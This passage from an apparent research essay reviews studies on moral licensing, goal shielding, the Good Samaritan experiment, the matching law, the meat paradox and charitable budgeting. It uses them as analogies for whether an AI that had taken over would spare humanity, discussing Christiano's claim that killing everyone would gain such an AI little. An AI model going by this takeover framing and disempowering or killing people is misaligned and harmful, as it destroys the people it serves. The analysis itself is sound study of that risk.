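Benoît Monin and Dale Miller began this line of research in 2001 with experiments on prejudice. In one, some people judged blatantly sexist statements, such as that most women are better off at home looking after the children, while others judged milder versions about "some women". Everyone then said whether a man or a woman would better suit a job at a cement company that involved touring building sites and negotiating contracts. Men who had had the chance to reject the blatant statements favoured a man more than those who had judged the milder ones. The effect size was 0.87 for men and 0.10 for women.

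In Monin and Miller's second study, people picked one of five job applicants. The strongest applicant was a white woman, a Black man or a white man, and the other four were always white men. People who had seen a strong woman or a strong Black man later expressed a stronger preference for men or for white people in a different hiring decision. This happened even when the analysis included people who hadn't picked the strongest applicant.

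Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) applied the idea to charity. They had people write a story about themselves using positive words such as "generous", negative words such as "greedy", or neutral words such as "book", then asked how much they would donate. People who had used positive words offered less than those who had used neutral ones. People who had used negative words offered more, as moral cleansing predicts.

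Nobody in that experiment had done anything good. Another team used the same writing task in the same year and found that positive words made people more helpful. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) repeated the original experiment with 105, 150 and 940 people and didn't find licensing in any of the three attempts.

### Correcting for missing studies

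*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. The studies averaged about 80 people each, and an experiment that small would detect a true effect of 0.31 less than a third of the time. The large share of successful studies in the literature therefore suggests that many failed ones were never published. Consistent with this, published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones.

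Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, re-analysed the data from a later and slightly larger meta-analysis. Both meta-analyses had wrongly recorded some of the failed replications as pointing towards licensing, and the later one had entered an effect of about 0.5 as more than 3. After Kuper and Bott fixed these errors and merged overlapping results, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27.

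Kuper and Bott then corrected for missing studies in two ways. One method, PET-PEESE, models how the effect changes with a study's precision. If journals mostly publish significant results, small studies will appear only when they happen to find large effects. Their fitted line predicts an effect of about 0.25 for a study with 80 people and about 0.04 for one with 1,000. Extended to a perfectly precise study, the line gives −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.16), where a negative value means consistency.

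Their other method, a selection model, estimates how much less likely a study is to be published if its result isn't significant, then calculates what the average would be without that filter. It gave 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29. This may be too high, because the model assumes that the filter operates at the usual threshold for significance, while some researchers in this field also count near misses as support. When Kuper and Bott moved the threshold to allow for this, the estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower, though they hadn't planned that analysis. The PET-PEESE estimate of −0.05 may be too low, since that method sometimes overcorrects. Values between 0.06 and 0.16 are compatible with both methods, so licensing might exist on average, but it would be at most about half as strong as Blanken and colleagues' estimate of 0.31.

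### Running the experiments again

New experiments avoid the problem of missing studies if researchers commit to publishing whatever they find. A project across many laboratories repeated Monin and Miller's first study with over 3,000 people. It found licensing, but the effect size was about 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the second study as a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data. They analysed answers from 932 Americans recruited online. When the later decision concerned ethnicity, the effect was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on whom they excluded. When it concerned gender, the effect was between −0.50 and −0.38, so people who had seen a strong woman applicant were considerably less inclined to favour a man afterwards, which is the opposite of licensing.

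A replicator might happen to choose an unusually weak study, so Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, drew theirs at random. They started with 224 articles and found about 110 experiments that they could run online. Students in a doctoral seminar at Berkeley each repeated one, with two and a half times as many participants as the original and a plan registered in advance. Because some experiments tested two conditions, this produced 25 findings:

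| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| Neither | 24% | 72% |

The 8% refers to two findings, one of which was only marginally significant. Of the 25 replications, 64% pointed in the same direction as the original, but if either direction were equally likely, a share at least that high would occur about one time in nine. The original studies had a median chance of only 11% of detecting effects as small as those the replications found.

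Donnelly and colleagues say the effects may be real but smaller than the original studies suggested, or many of the original findings may have been false positives. They had to leave out every experiment that requires people to meet, which is an important limitation.

### Giving less and doing harm

Both replications that pointed to licensing were about bad behaviour, such as under-reporting income. Of the five that found consistency, three were about charitable giving and two about the environment.

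*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split in a much larger set of studies. Earlier meta-analyses had included only experiments by researchers who expected licensing, which biases the result towards licensing. This one included any experiment in which people did, recalled or imagined something good and then had a chance to do something good or bad. The 217 effects, from 31,242 people, averaged 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

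When the later act was bad, such as cheating, the average effect was 0.25 in the direction of licensing, though it fell to about zero after correction for missing studies. When the later act was good, such as donating, the average was only 0.03 even before correction. The exception was research on the *foot-in-the-door* technique, in which somebody makes a small request and follows it with a larger one. Those experiments showed consistency, with an average effect of −0.44. In one of them, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

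The 0.03 is the relevant figure for the founder's share, because the question is whether she gives less after giving. As far as these experiments show, she doesn't. The −0.44 is encouraging, but it covers only cases in which someone comes back and asks for more. Most foot-in-the-door studies are also old and small, with a median of 74 people, and it is hard to find out how many failed studies went unpublished.

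Neither theory of licensing predicted this split. Credits shouldn't work when the later act is plainly wrong and contradicts the earlier one, since people don't want to look like hypocrites, but the uncorrected effect was 0.25 in these cases too. Credentials should work when the later act is ambiguous and of the same kind as the earlier one, but the average effect there was slightly toward consistency. These tests are rough, because Ferguson and colleagues treated a failure to do good as ambiguous and a misdeed as plainly wrong. They later sorted the misdeeds by whether people could give an innocent explanation, and the results still didn't fit either theory.

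Another explanation is that people use a past good deed as an excuse when they want one, much as some players in dictator games chose not to learn what their decision would cost the other person. Cheating brings in money, so it is tempting enough for people to want an excuse, while declining to donate only saves money and may not seem to need one.

The evidence for cleansing looks somewhat better. Ferguson and colleagues found in a second meta-analysis, of 132 effects from 14,443 people, that people who had done, recalled or imagined something bad were then more likely to do something good, with an effect size of 0.27. A weak motive to do good might therefore influence people more than usual after their dominant goal has led them to behave badly.

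### Whether anyone is watching

In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) propose a reason why older experiments found licensing and recent ones mostly haven't. Psychologists have moved much of their research online, where participants are alone. If licensing depends on having shown someone else that you are a good person, it should fade when nobody is there.

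Rotella and colleagues collected 155 effects from 115 experiments with 21,770 people. Two coders judged how closely other people had observed the participants in each experiment. Some reports gave too little detail to judge this, which left 119 effects. To correct for missing studies, Rotella and colleagues averaged over 36 statistical models with different assumptions about which results go unpublished.

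| Who could see what participants did | Effects | People | Uncorrected effect | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others were present but not directly watching | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Someone watched or would see their answers | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

After correction, licensing appears only where someone was explicitly watching. The evidence there is moderate, as the data are about nine times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. The estimated effect is 0.51, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.79, so it could be anything from negligible to large.

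Reputation explains this pattern better than self-image does. People know they have done something good whether or not anyone saw, so if they behaved less well afterwards because they felt entitled to, they should do so just as much in private. Rotella and colleagues suggest that a good reputation is easier to keep than to build, so people who have made a good impression can relax a little without losing it. They don't claim to have ruled out self-image, since few of the experiments set out to test it and people may not think about their own character unless something prompts them.

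Comparing experiments can't prove that observation causes licensing, because nobody randomly assigned which experiments had an audience. Those with an audience differed in other ways, including size. They had about 50 people per effect, compared with about 220 where nobody was watching, and small studies are the most likely to be published because of a chance result. With only 11 effects, a correction for missing studies has little data to use. Rotella and colleagues found that observation still mattered after they allowed for whether a study was published or took place online. But they had too few studies to test combinations of features, and they didn't rate the quality of the experiments.

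Other results fit the reputation account less well. If the licence comes from impressing one observer, it shouldn't carry over to someone who didn't see the first act. Ferguson and colleagues compared experiments in which both acts seemed to have the same audience with experiments in which the audiences seemed unrelated, and found no reliable difference. Xiao and colleagues measured how much participants worried about their reputation and found no sign that this changed the effect of credentials. Neither test is decisive, since the first mixed very different kinds of study, and Xiao's participants were alone at their computers.

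A direct test would be fairly cheap. A researcher could have some people do a good deed and others a neutral task, have the same person watch half of each group throughout, and then ask everyone to donate. If the good deed's effect is about 0.5 standard deviations with an observer and zero without one, 500 people would give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Good and bad deeds in daily life

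Everyday life has more observers than an online survey, so it might show more licensing. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days, asking whether they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Of the 13,240 reports, 29% mentioned such an act.

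People who had done something good earlier in the day were more likely than average to do something bad later, and less likely to do another good thing. Licensing predicts this pattern, but the experiments found no such effect on later good acts. People who had benefited from a good deed were more likely to do one themselves.

But Hofmann and colleagues didn't assign people to do good deeds. Someone who spends the day among people has more chances to behave both well and badly than someone who stays at home. That could explain the extra bad acts, but not the drop in good ones. A person who has just reported a kindness may also set a higher bar for reporting the next. And the study compares events within a single day, so it can't show whether someone who behaved less well in the evening made up for it the next week.

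*The Price of Conscience*, a conference paper from August 2026, covers years instead of hours. It uses a long-running survey of American households to compare changes in people's habits with changes in their donations. Giving rose alongside questionable habits. When religious people drank more, they also gave more to religious causes. When environmentalists used more petrol, they gave more to environmental causes, and people who spent more on luxuries gave more to the poor. This looks like cleansing, but the two changes happened together, so the gift might have come first and licensed the drinking. A rise in income could also increase both luxury spending and donations.

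### How much a licence could cost a weak motive

The effect sizes look less worrying when applied to the founder's monthly appeals. Suppose willingness to give follows a bell curve and the founder normally says yes to 20% of appeals. Blanken and colleagues' uncorrected effect of 0.31 would lower her chance of saying yes to about 12% just after a gift. If the licensing effect lasted for only the next appeal, her long-run rate would still be 18.6%. With the 0.51 that Rotella and colleagues estimate for people under observation, the long-run rate would be 18%. The foot-in-the-door effect would instead raise it to about 23%.

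A licensing effect that lasted much longer could do more damage, but the experiments provide little evidence about that. Ferguson and colleagues included only studies that measured both acts in the same session, so their results cover the next few minutes or so. Hofmann and colleagues' diary study covers the rest of the day. Nobody in this literature has shown that one gift reduces the total the same person gives over the year.

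Licensing is therefore a poor reason to expect a weak motive to lose its share, especially for an agent with nobody to impress, as an AI that had taken over might be. The evidence for consistency is also too weak to predict that the share will grow. The founder's gift in March is probably better evidence of what she values than of how making the gift will affect what she does in April.

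## Whether a weak motive survives conflict with a dominant goal

The founder's $500 gift in March took nothing from her company except a little of her money. Suppose the children's charity invites her to spend Thursday afternoon at its clinic, and an important investor can only see her then. Under the CES formula, she would divide her time according to the weight she gives each. In practice, she may be so busy preparing for the investor that she forgets about the clinic. If dominant goals often have this effect, a weak motive could get much less than its weight suggests.

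### When a strong goal crowds out the rest

Commitment to one goal can suppress a person's other goals, which psychologists call *goal shielding*. Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002) describe six studies of it in *Forgetting all else*. In the basic task, they flashed a word for one of a person's goals too briefly to be noticed, then timed how quickly the person recognised words for their other goals. People were slower when the flashed word named a goal they were committed to, which suggests that it had suppressed the others, and the suppression was stronger when they were more committed.

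The suppression was stronger when two goals served the same broader purpose, and weaker when the second goal helped with the first. If the founder started her company to improve children's health, the clinic is a competing way to do that, so she may be more likely to forget it than a founder who sells accounting software. If the visit would also bring the company good publicity, she is more likely to remember it.

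These delays last a fraction of a second, which is very different from neglecting a cause for years. The method also calls for some caution, because other experiments that used words to activate goals have a poor replication record. FORRT's *The automated will* lists one attempt to repeat a well-known study of this kind, which failed. FORRT's *Increasing and decreasing motor and cognitive output* lists four attempts to repeat another; three failed and one had mixed results. None of these studies tested goal shielding itself.

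How someone is attached to a goal may matter as much as how strongly. Jocelyn Bélanger and colleagues (2013) compared two kinds of passion for an activity. People with a *harmonious* passion spend a lot of time on the activity but can put it down, while people with an *obsessive* passion feel driven to do it even when it damages the rest of their lives. They found that only the obsessive kind went with suppressing competing goals. Two founders who both work 80 hours a week could therefore treat the clinic's invitation differently.

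*On the psychology of extremism* (Kruglanski, Szumowska and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to much larger commitments. Most people have several basic needs, and each limits what they will do for the sake of the others. A hungry person who also wants her neighbours' respect doesn't steal their food. Under *motivational imbalance*, one need becomes so dominant that it crowds out the rest and loosens the limits they set. *The Call of the Wild* (Kruglanski, Szumowska and Kopetz, 2021) argues that the same mechanism produces both admirable and destructive extremism. ISSEP's *Living on the Edge* explains that the theory's cases include both terrorists and Nobel laureates.

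Under this theory, ambition could crowd out the founder's concern for children without the loss showing up in her accounts. That concern leads her to give $2,000 to the clinic, and it also stops her from selling an app that keeps children up at night. Without it, she might sell the app and still pay the $2,000 by standing order, so her share for helping would stay at 2%.

In other species, such an imbalance is usually brief, according to *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession*. A starving animal takes risks until it has eaten. Human extremists can keep going for years, because they believe a story that ties violence to personal significance, and their friends or relatives believe it too. The theory is hard to test because it covers so many kinds of behaviour. It is much easier to say that one need had become dominant after somebody has given up everything for a cause than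 to identify such people in advance.

### The hurried seminarians

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, set up a conflict between helping someone and being on time. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and then walk to the next building to record it. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials walk past an injured man and a despised foreigner stops to help him. The others were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were already late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest they had a few minutes to spare. In an alley on the way, each student came across a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

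| Hurry | Students | Offered some help |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Intermediate | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| High | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Darley and Batson report percentages, but these are the only numbers of students that fit them. The famous 10% of hurried students who stopped was therefore one student out of ten. If one more had stopped, it would have been 20%. Hurry had a statistically significant effect, but the experiment was too small to show how large the effect is.

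Ten of the 19 students who were going to talk about the Good Samaritan helped, compared with six of the other 21. A gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in nine, so it isn't statistically significant, and textbooks often say that thinking about the parable made no difference. But with only 40 students, an effect would have had to be huge to be significant. Anthony Greenwald re-analysed the data in 1975 using Bayesian methods and argued that they favour the conclusion that the parable did make people more helpful.

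The parable may have mattered mainly to students who weren't in a hurry. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 5, those students averaged 3.8 if they had been reading it and 1.7 if they hadn't, while the most hurried students averaged 1.0 and 0.5. But the 3.8 comes from only five students and the 1.7 from three, so this is weak evidence that reminders work only on people with time to spare.

In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students remembered the man as possibly needing help, but some said they hadn't seen it that way at the time, which sounds like goal shielding. Others reached the second building looking anxious, so they seem to have understood the situation and decided to walk on. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying because an experimenter was relying on them, and attribute the failure to stop to conflict rather than callousness.

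Batson and other colleagues tested that explanation in 1978 with another 40 students, this time varying how much the student's appointment mattered to the research. Among those in a hurry, 70% stopped for the victim when the appointment hardly mattered and 10% when it was essential. Each figure again comes from only ten people, but the difference suggests that whether students stopped depended more on how much stopping would harm the competing goal than on the hurry itself.

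Some students in the original experiment imposed their own ideas of help, as Soares worries a helper might. They wouldn't leave the man alone even after he had told them several times that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest. They had a plan, such as taking him for coffee or telling him about Christ, and nothing he said changed it. These students tended to hold more orthodox religious beliefs. Others offered help more tentatively and paid attention to what the man said he needed. This comparison is weak evidence because it involves only the 16 students who helped, and Darley and Batson made it after seeing the results.

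There seems to be no large replication of the seminary experiment. Twenty-one laboratories tested a different kind of time pressure on 3,596 people by making some of them decide quickly how much to contribute in an economic game. When the analysis included everyone, the pressure had no effect on cooperation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*. But having to think fast doesn't put a generous person in conflict with another goal, as being late for an appointment does.

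### When a weak motive gets its turn

The founder could miss the clinic on Thursday and go the following week. John Atkinson and David Birch developed a theory of how this could happen in their 1970 book *The Dynamics of Action*. People are always doing something, so they set out to explain when people change from one activity to another. In their theory, situations strengthen a person's urges, and at any moment she acts on the strongest one. Acting on an urge weakens it, while an urge she doesn't act on persists and keeps growing as long as something strengthens it.

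In a simplified example, the founder's urge to work stays at 100 points, while her urge to help the children starts at zero and grows by two points a day. She works for 50 days, until the second urge reaches 100. She then spends a day at the clinic, and that urge falls back to zero. She therefore helps on one day in 51, or about 2% of the time. If the urge grew by only 0.2 points a day, she would help about every 500 days. With a weaker motive she would help less often, but she would always help eventually.

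In the full theory, acting on an urge gradually weakens it, at a rate proportional to its strength. The time a person spends on each activity over a long period then depends on how fast the urge for it grows and how fast acting on the urge weakens it. If the founder's urge to work grows 49 times as fast as her urge to help, and the two are equally easy to satisfy, she spends exactly 2% of her time helping. She would choose the same share with Cobb-Douglas preferences, but the theory doesn't require her to compare the value of the two goals.

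The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that an unmet urge doesn't fade. Suppose the founder's urge to help loses 5% of its strength every day as her memories of the clinic fade. It then stops growing at 40 points, where the daily loss equals the daily gain, and she never goes. Reluctance only delays her, because Atkinson and Birch treat it as a resistance that builds up to a certain level and stays there. If she dislikes hospitals enough to add 30 points of resistance, the urge has to reach 130 instead of 100, and she goes after 65 days.

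Psychologists have rarely tested the theory on anything like charity. Some urges grow with neglect, like hunger or the wish to see a friend, while others can fade, like the wish to learn the piano. Concern for distant strangers could well fade too unless something keeps renewing it.

Much firmer evidence comes from animals choosing between two sources of food. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein let pigeons peck at either of two keys, each of which paid out food at irregular intervals. The pigeons divided their pecks in roughly the same proportion as the food they got, a pattern that psychologists call the *matching law*:

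B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here *B* is the amount of behaviour directed at each source and *R* is the amount of reward it provides. A pigeon that gets 98% of its food from the left key still pecks the right key about 2% of the time. This is the best-replicated finding in this area, and researchers have repeated it many times with several species, including people. When behaviour departs from the law, it usually does so in favour of the weaker option. In a later version of the law, B₁/B₂ is proportional to (R₁/R₂)^a, and *a* is often around 0.8. With rewards of 98 to 2, an *a* of 0.8 raises the weaker option's share from 2% to about 4.3%.

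But animals in these experiments keep returning to a weaker option largely when neglecting it makes it more rewarding. The pigeon has a good reason to keep checking the right key, because the longer it stays away, the more likely food is to be waiting there. If each peck on a key always has the same chance of producing food, staying away brings no benefit, and animals mostly settle on the better key and abandon the other, like the founder with linear preferences.

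How often an animal does something is also a poor guide to how well that behaviour withstands disruption. *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* argues that the rate of a response depends mainly on what the response earns, while its resistance to disruption depends mainly on how much reward the animal has had in that setting. If people are similar, how much the founder gives in quiet months may not predict whether she gives when the company is close to bankruptcy.

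### Changing goals after progress

People may also turn to another goal because the first is going well. Fishbach and Dhar (2005), in *Goals as Excuses or Guides*, distinguish between seeing work towards a goal as progress, which leaves a person free to attend to something else, and seeing it as a sign of how much she cares about the goal, which gives her a reason to carry on.

In their first study, 45 women who wanted to lose weight marked how far they were from their ideal weight. The scale ended at 25 pounds for some and 5 pounds for others, so a difference of 4 pounds looked small on the first scale and large on the second. Afterwards, 85% of the women who had used the 25-pound scale, which made them seem closer to their goal, chose a chocolate bar over an apple as a parting gift, compared with 58% of those who had used the 5-pound scale.

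Another study asked 50 students to imagine studying hard for a day and making similar efforts to save money or stay healthy. Half rated how much progress these efforts represented, and half rated how much commitment they showed. The first group rated themselves more likely to do something inconsistent with the goal afterwards, such as going out with friends (4.73 against 3.97 on a seven-point scale). A third study made 40 students feel either ahead or behind in their work by showing them how long another student had supposedly studied. Those who felt ahead were more interested in going out, although they had studied for about as long as those who felt behind.

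Expected progress seemed to have the same effect. Among 52 students at a university gym, those arriving were more interested in a heavy dinner than those leaving, and more optimistic about the benefits of their workout. Fishbach and Dhar take this as evidence that people use the progress they expect to make to justify indulging, but the exercise itself could also have changed what the students felt like eating.

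This could help or harm the founder's weak motive. After closing a big funding round, she might feel free to spend an afternoon at the clinic. But planning to give away her fortune at 60 might make her feel free to give nothing at 40. The studies weakly support either prediction, since each had about 20 to 26 people per group and several results were barely significant. There seems to be no direct replication of them. FORRT's *Dynamics of self-regulation* records that in 2015 a large project tried and failed to replicate a related experiment by Minjung Koo and Fishbach.

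Another experiment suggested that people who feel a conflict between two goals spend more time on work and less on leisure, because work is easier to justify. That would favour the founder's company over her afternoons at the clinic. Researchers who check published findings on the blog Data Colada repeated the experiment in 2021 and concluded that any such effect was too small for the original study of 210 people to detect.

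### Needs that wait and chances that pass

These two bodies of evidence are compatible because they describe different situations. We expect a strong goal to keep a person from acting on a weak one when she is absorbed in the strong goal, a delay would be harmful, and nothing reminds her of the alternative. We expect her to act on the weak motive sometimes when the same choice keeps coming up, the dominant goal is going reasonably well, and neglecting the weak motive makes it stronger.

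The long-run outcome depends on whether the opportunity to help is still there later. The founder can make up for a missed visit, so her children lose little even if she is completely absorbed in her company for a month. But the seminarian who walks past a man in an alley can't decide next week to help him. If an AI acted on a weak concern for people only after finishing some urgent project, the outcome for those people would depend heavily on what the project did to them in the meantime.

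### Spending for and against animals

Both sides of the argument about AI appeal to how people treat animals. Christiano says that people care slightly about what cows want and kill them only for a real gain. Some of his critics reply that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. Both claims are right, at least as far as spending is concerned.

Americans gave $24.57 billion to environmental and animal causes in 2025, according to *As America Nears 250, Giving USA 2026 Highlights Changing Giving Trends*. That was about 0.08% of the country's GDP of a little over $30 trillion, or 800 times Christiano's millionth. But the category includes money for climate campaigns, parks and shelters for cats and dogs. If only a tenth of it went to animals of any kind, the share would still be about 80 millionths of GDP. Groups that work for farmed animals get much less. By rough estimates,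 they receive $200–300 million a year worldwide, or two to three millionths of a world economy of more than $110 trillion.

| Spending in a year | Amount | Millionths of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| American gifts to the environment and animals | $24.57 billion | 800 |
| The same, if a tenth is for animals | $2.5 billion | 80 |
| Worldwide funding of groups for farmed animals | $0.2–0.3 billion | 2–3 (of world GDP) |
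| American spending on meat in shops | over $100 billion | over 3,000 |

Christiano's claim passes this test, though only narrowly for the animals that people use most. The table leaves out some things people do for animals, such as spending public money on wildlife and paying extra for meat and eggs from farms with higher standards.

The last row covers only meat that Americans buy in shops. Milk, eggs, fish and restaurant meals would add a great deal. Even so, this spending is more than four times what Americans gave to the environment and animals, and several hundred times what farmed-animal groups receive worldwide. American slaughterhouses kill about ten billion land animals a year, nearly 30 for each person in the country, and most are chickens. Over 80 billion are killed worldwide, not counting fish. Farmed-animal groups receive about a third of a cent for each of them.

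People buy meat to eat, and most would presumably be happy to have the same dinner without the killing if it cost no more, so their spending on meat doesn't measure how much they want to harm animals. The better test of Christiano's claim is how small a gain people will kill an animal for.

The egg industry provides an example. Male chicks from egg-laying breeds don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries kill roughly seven billion of them a year, usually on the day they hatch. Machines can now identify male eggs before they hatch, which adds about one or two cents to the price of each egg sold. For the average American, who eats some 280 eggs a year, that would come to around $4 a year, or about 50 millionths of US GDP per person. Germany and France have banned the killing, but most countries have not. Few shoppers know about the killing, so ignorance must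 partly explain why it continues.

Christiano could fairly reply that 50 millionths is much more than he is asking for. He thinks killing everyone would gain an AI at most a billionth of its resources, and a billionth of the same average income is about a hundredth of a cent. Nobody has tested whether people would kill animals for so little, because hardly any real choice has stakes that small. But the chick example shows that people can spend more than a millionth of their resources on animals in general and still not use a cheap way to spare billions of them.

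A weak motive may also prevail more often when people vote than when they shop. In 2018, 63% of California's voters backed a law against selling eggs from caged hens, even though most American eggs came from caged hens at the time. A shopper who wants better conditions for hens pays the whole extra cost of her own eggs and has almost no effect on the industry. Her vote hardly affects what she will pay, but if her side wins, everyone has to contribute. This difference between voting and buying would not arise for an AI acting alone.

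### The meat paradox

Psychologists call the combination of caring about animals and eating them the *meat paradox*. People can resolve the conflict by eating less meat or by thinking less of the animals. Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian (2010) gave people either dried beef or nuts to eat, then asked about their concern for animals. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and rated a cow's moral status lower.

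In 2012, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues found that people attributed less of a mind to animals they considered more edible. In another experiment, people who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards attributed less of a mind to the animal it came from than people who expected to eat fruit. In 2024, Tyler Jacobs and colleagues published a registered replication of part of this work, which again found that people see less of a mind in animals they regard as food. The correlation between edibility and perceived mind could mean that people prefer to eat animals with simpler minds, so experiments that change what people eat or expect to eat are more informative.

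In the founder's formulas, a conflict changes how much she spends on helping but not her weight of 0.02. The meat paradox suggests that the conflict can also reduce the weight, or change the beliefs her concern depends on. If her company made money from the app that keeps children up at night, she might come to believe that children need less sleep than doctors say. She would still feel as kind as ever, and researchers who asked how much she cared about children might find no change, because only her beliefs about them would be different.

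People don't do this to every animal they benefit from, and these experiments measured ratings made minutes before or after a meal. Some people also resolve the conflict by becoming vegetarian. Vegetarians are a small minority in most countries, though, and worldwide meat consumption per person has nearly doubled since 1961.

### Protecting land that nobody needs

About 17% of the world's land now has some form of protection, more than eight times the founder's 2%. By that measure, wild animals do much better than farmed ones, but the protected land tends to be remote. *High and Far* (2009), by Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff, compared protected areas in 147 countries with the rest of each country's land. In most countries, the protected areas were higher, steeper and further from roads and cities. Land with the strictest protection tended to be more remote still.

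Farmers and builders would have left much of this land alone anyway. In a second study, published in 2011, Joppa and Pfaff compared protected land with similar unprotected land nearby. They found that protection reduced the loss of natural vegetation in 75% of countries. But in about 80% of countries, restricting the comparison to similar land cut the estimated benefit by half or more.

The percentage of land therefore says little about how much people gave up for nature. It is as if the founder donated 17% of her company's stock to the clinic, all of it products that she couldn't sell. Some of the gift might be useful, and it would certainly be better than nothing, but it would show only that she prefers helping to throwing things away. (Remote mountains can also be good places for wildlife, and cheap land lets a government protect more of it, so the choice isn't always a sign of indifference.)

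This pattern is encouraging for people only if Earth is like a remote mountain to the AI. Earth is tiny and unremarkable compared with everything an AI might eventually reach. But at first it has all the factories, power stations and mines, so it is more like the best farmland in the country.

### Outspent or used up

The founder spends 49 times as much on her company as on the children, but the company doesn't make the children any worse off, so every dollar she gives them is a gain. Cows are in a different situation, because people's dominant goal uses up the animals they care a little about. If the founder's factory did $5,000 of damage a year to the children's drinking water, she could keep giving them $2,000 a year and still leave them $3,000 a year worse off than if she had never existed.

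A weak motive's share therefore achieves less when the two goals compete for the same object. Suppose a landowner has 100 acres of woodland where songbirds live. She has Cobb-Douglas preferences, with a weight of 0.98 on timber and 0.02 on acres left standing for the birds, so she fells 98 acres and leaves two. If the birds need at least ten acres to survive, they die out, even though she left them the full share her preferences assign.

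Now suppose she also owns 9,900 acres of forest without any songbirds. Two per cent of 10,000 acres is 200, which is more than the birds' wood covers, so she leaves all 100 acres standing and gets her timber elsewhere. Her preferences are the same, but she no longer needs the birds' wood. This is roughly Christiano's picture of an AI with a universe to expand into.

Greater wealth helps the birds here because it comes from something other than the birds. It hasn't helped farmed animals, because people usually buy more meat as they get richer. Wild mammals have lost much of their habitat to farms, and livestock now outweigh them by more than ten to one. Whales did better in the end. By the time the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, whales were scarce and cheap substitutes for their oil were easy to find, so most countries gave up very little by sparing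 them.

People would probably be in the position of the wild mammals rather than the cows. An AI is unlikely to want people as a raw material the way people want beef, but it might want the land, energy and clean air that people need. The order in which it gets resources then matters as much as the total. Suppose the landowner can't reach her other 9,900 acres without a road, and the road costs as much as the timber from 95 acres. She will fell 95 acres of the birds' wood to pay for it. Once she is rich she would gladly spare the wood, but by then the birds are gone. Christiano estimates that sparing people would delay an AI by only about a month. If that is right, the AI is like a landowner who could pay for the road some other way after a short wait.

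## Whether pledges, budgets and fixed rules protect a share

People often protect a weak motive by deciding in advance what to set aside for it, so that they don't have to weigh it against their dominant goal every time the two conflict. The landowner who fells the birds' wood to pay for a road might have spared it if she had put it in a trust before she needed the money.

The founder could give to the clinic through a standing order. Suppose she has a chance every week to send it $40, and that helping is worth $45 to her. She would gain $5 by giving, but making the payment takes ten minutes, which she values at $15 because she could spend them on her company. So she never gives. If she instead spends ten minutes once to set up a standing order, she gains $5 a week for a year and the clinic gets $2,080, about 2% of her income. Her preferences are the same in both cases. Greenblatt's remark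 about tiny priorities describes the first case, and the standing order avoids the problem with little effort.

But it doesn't stop her from cancelling the payments when the company runs short of cash. The clinic is protected from a change of mind only if cancelling is difficult or costly.

### Budgets for giving

Many people set informal budgets for different kinds of spending and roughly track what they spend on each, which psychologists call *mental budgeting*. Chip Heath and Jack Soll (1996), in *Mental Budgeting and Consumer Decisions*, asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket in a week when they had already paid to watch a sports match. People were less willing than if they had got into the match free, or had spent the same money on something unrelated to entertainment. They seemed to feel they had used up the week's entertainment money. The effect was larger for purchases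 that were more typical of their category.

Heath and Soll point out that people can't foresee every opportunity, so they sometimes set a budget too low and miss things they would have enjoyed. The founder's giving budget could also be too low. If she sets aside $2,000, the children will probably get $2,000, but the budget might stop her from giving more in a year when they need more.

If people have a fixed amount for charity, whatever they give to disaster victims has to come out of their gifts to other causes. Deryugina and Marx (2021) tested this in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, using American tax data from before and after deadly tornadoes. They looked at places in the same state as the tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, where people had heard about the damage but hadn't suffered it. Households there gave about $2 million more for each person the tornado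 killed, and charities based in those places didn't lose donations. In an earlier version of the study, Deryugina and Marx could rule out losses to those charities of more than 16% of the extra money. The donors may still have given less to charities based elsewhere, and the data cover only people who file tax returns.

*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) tracked donations around major disaster appeals in Britain. Gifts to the appeals rose and didn't fall below normal afterwards. Gifts to other charities also rose at first, then fell enough to cancel the rise. The appeals seem to have prompted people to make their usual gifts early, as the founder might pay the clinic in March instead of June because she already had her chequebook out. That suggests a looser kind of budget, in which people have a fairly settled idea of what their regular causes should get and treat a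 disaster as an extra.

By contrast, *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, by Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, reports that in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, donations to the American Red Cross rise by 34.9% and political donations fall by 18.8%. A single budget for good causes would explain this, but other charities should then lose donations too, which neither of the other studies found. Donors might just think less about politics while a disaster dominates the news.

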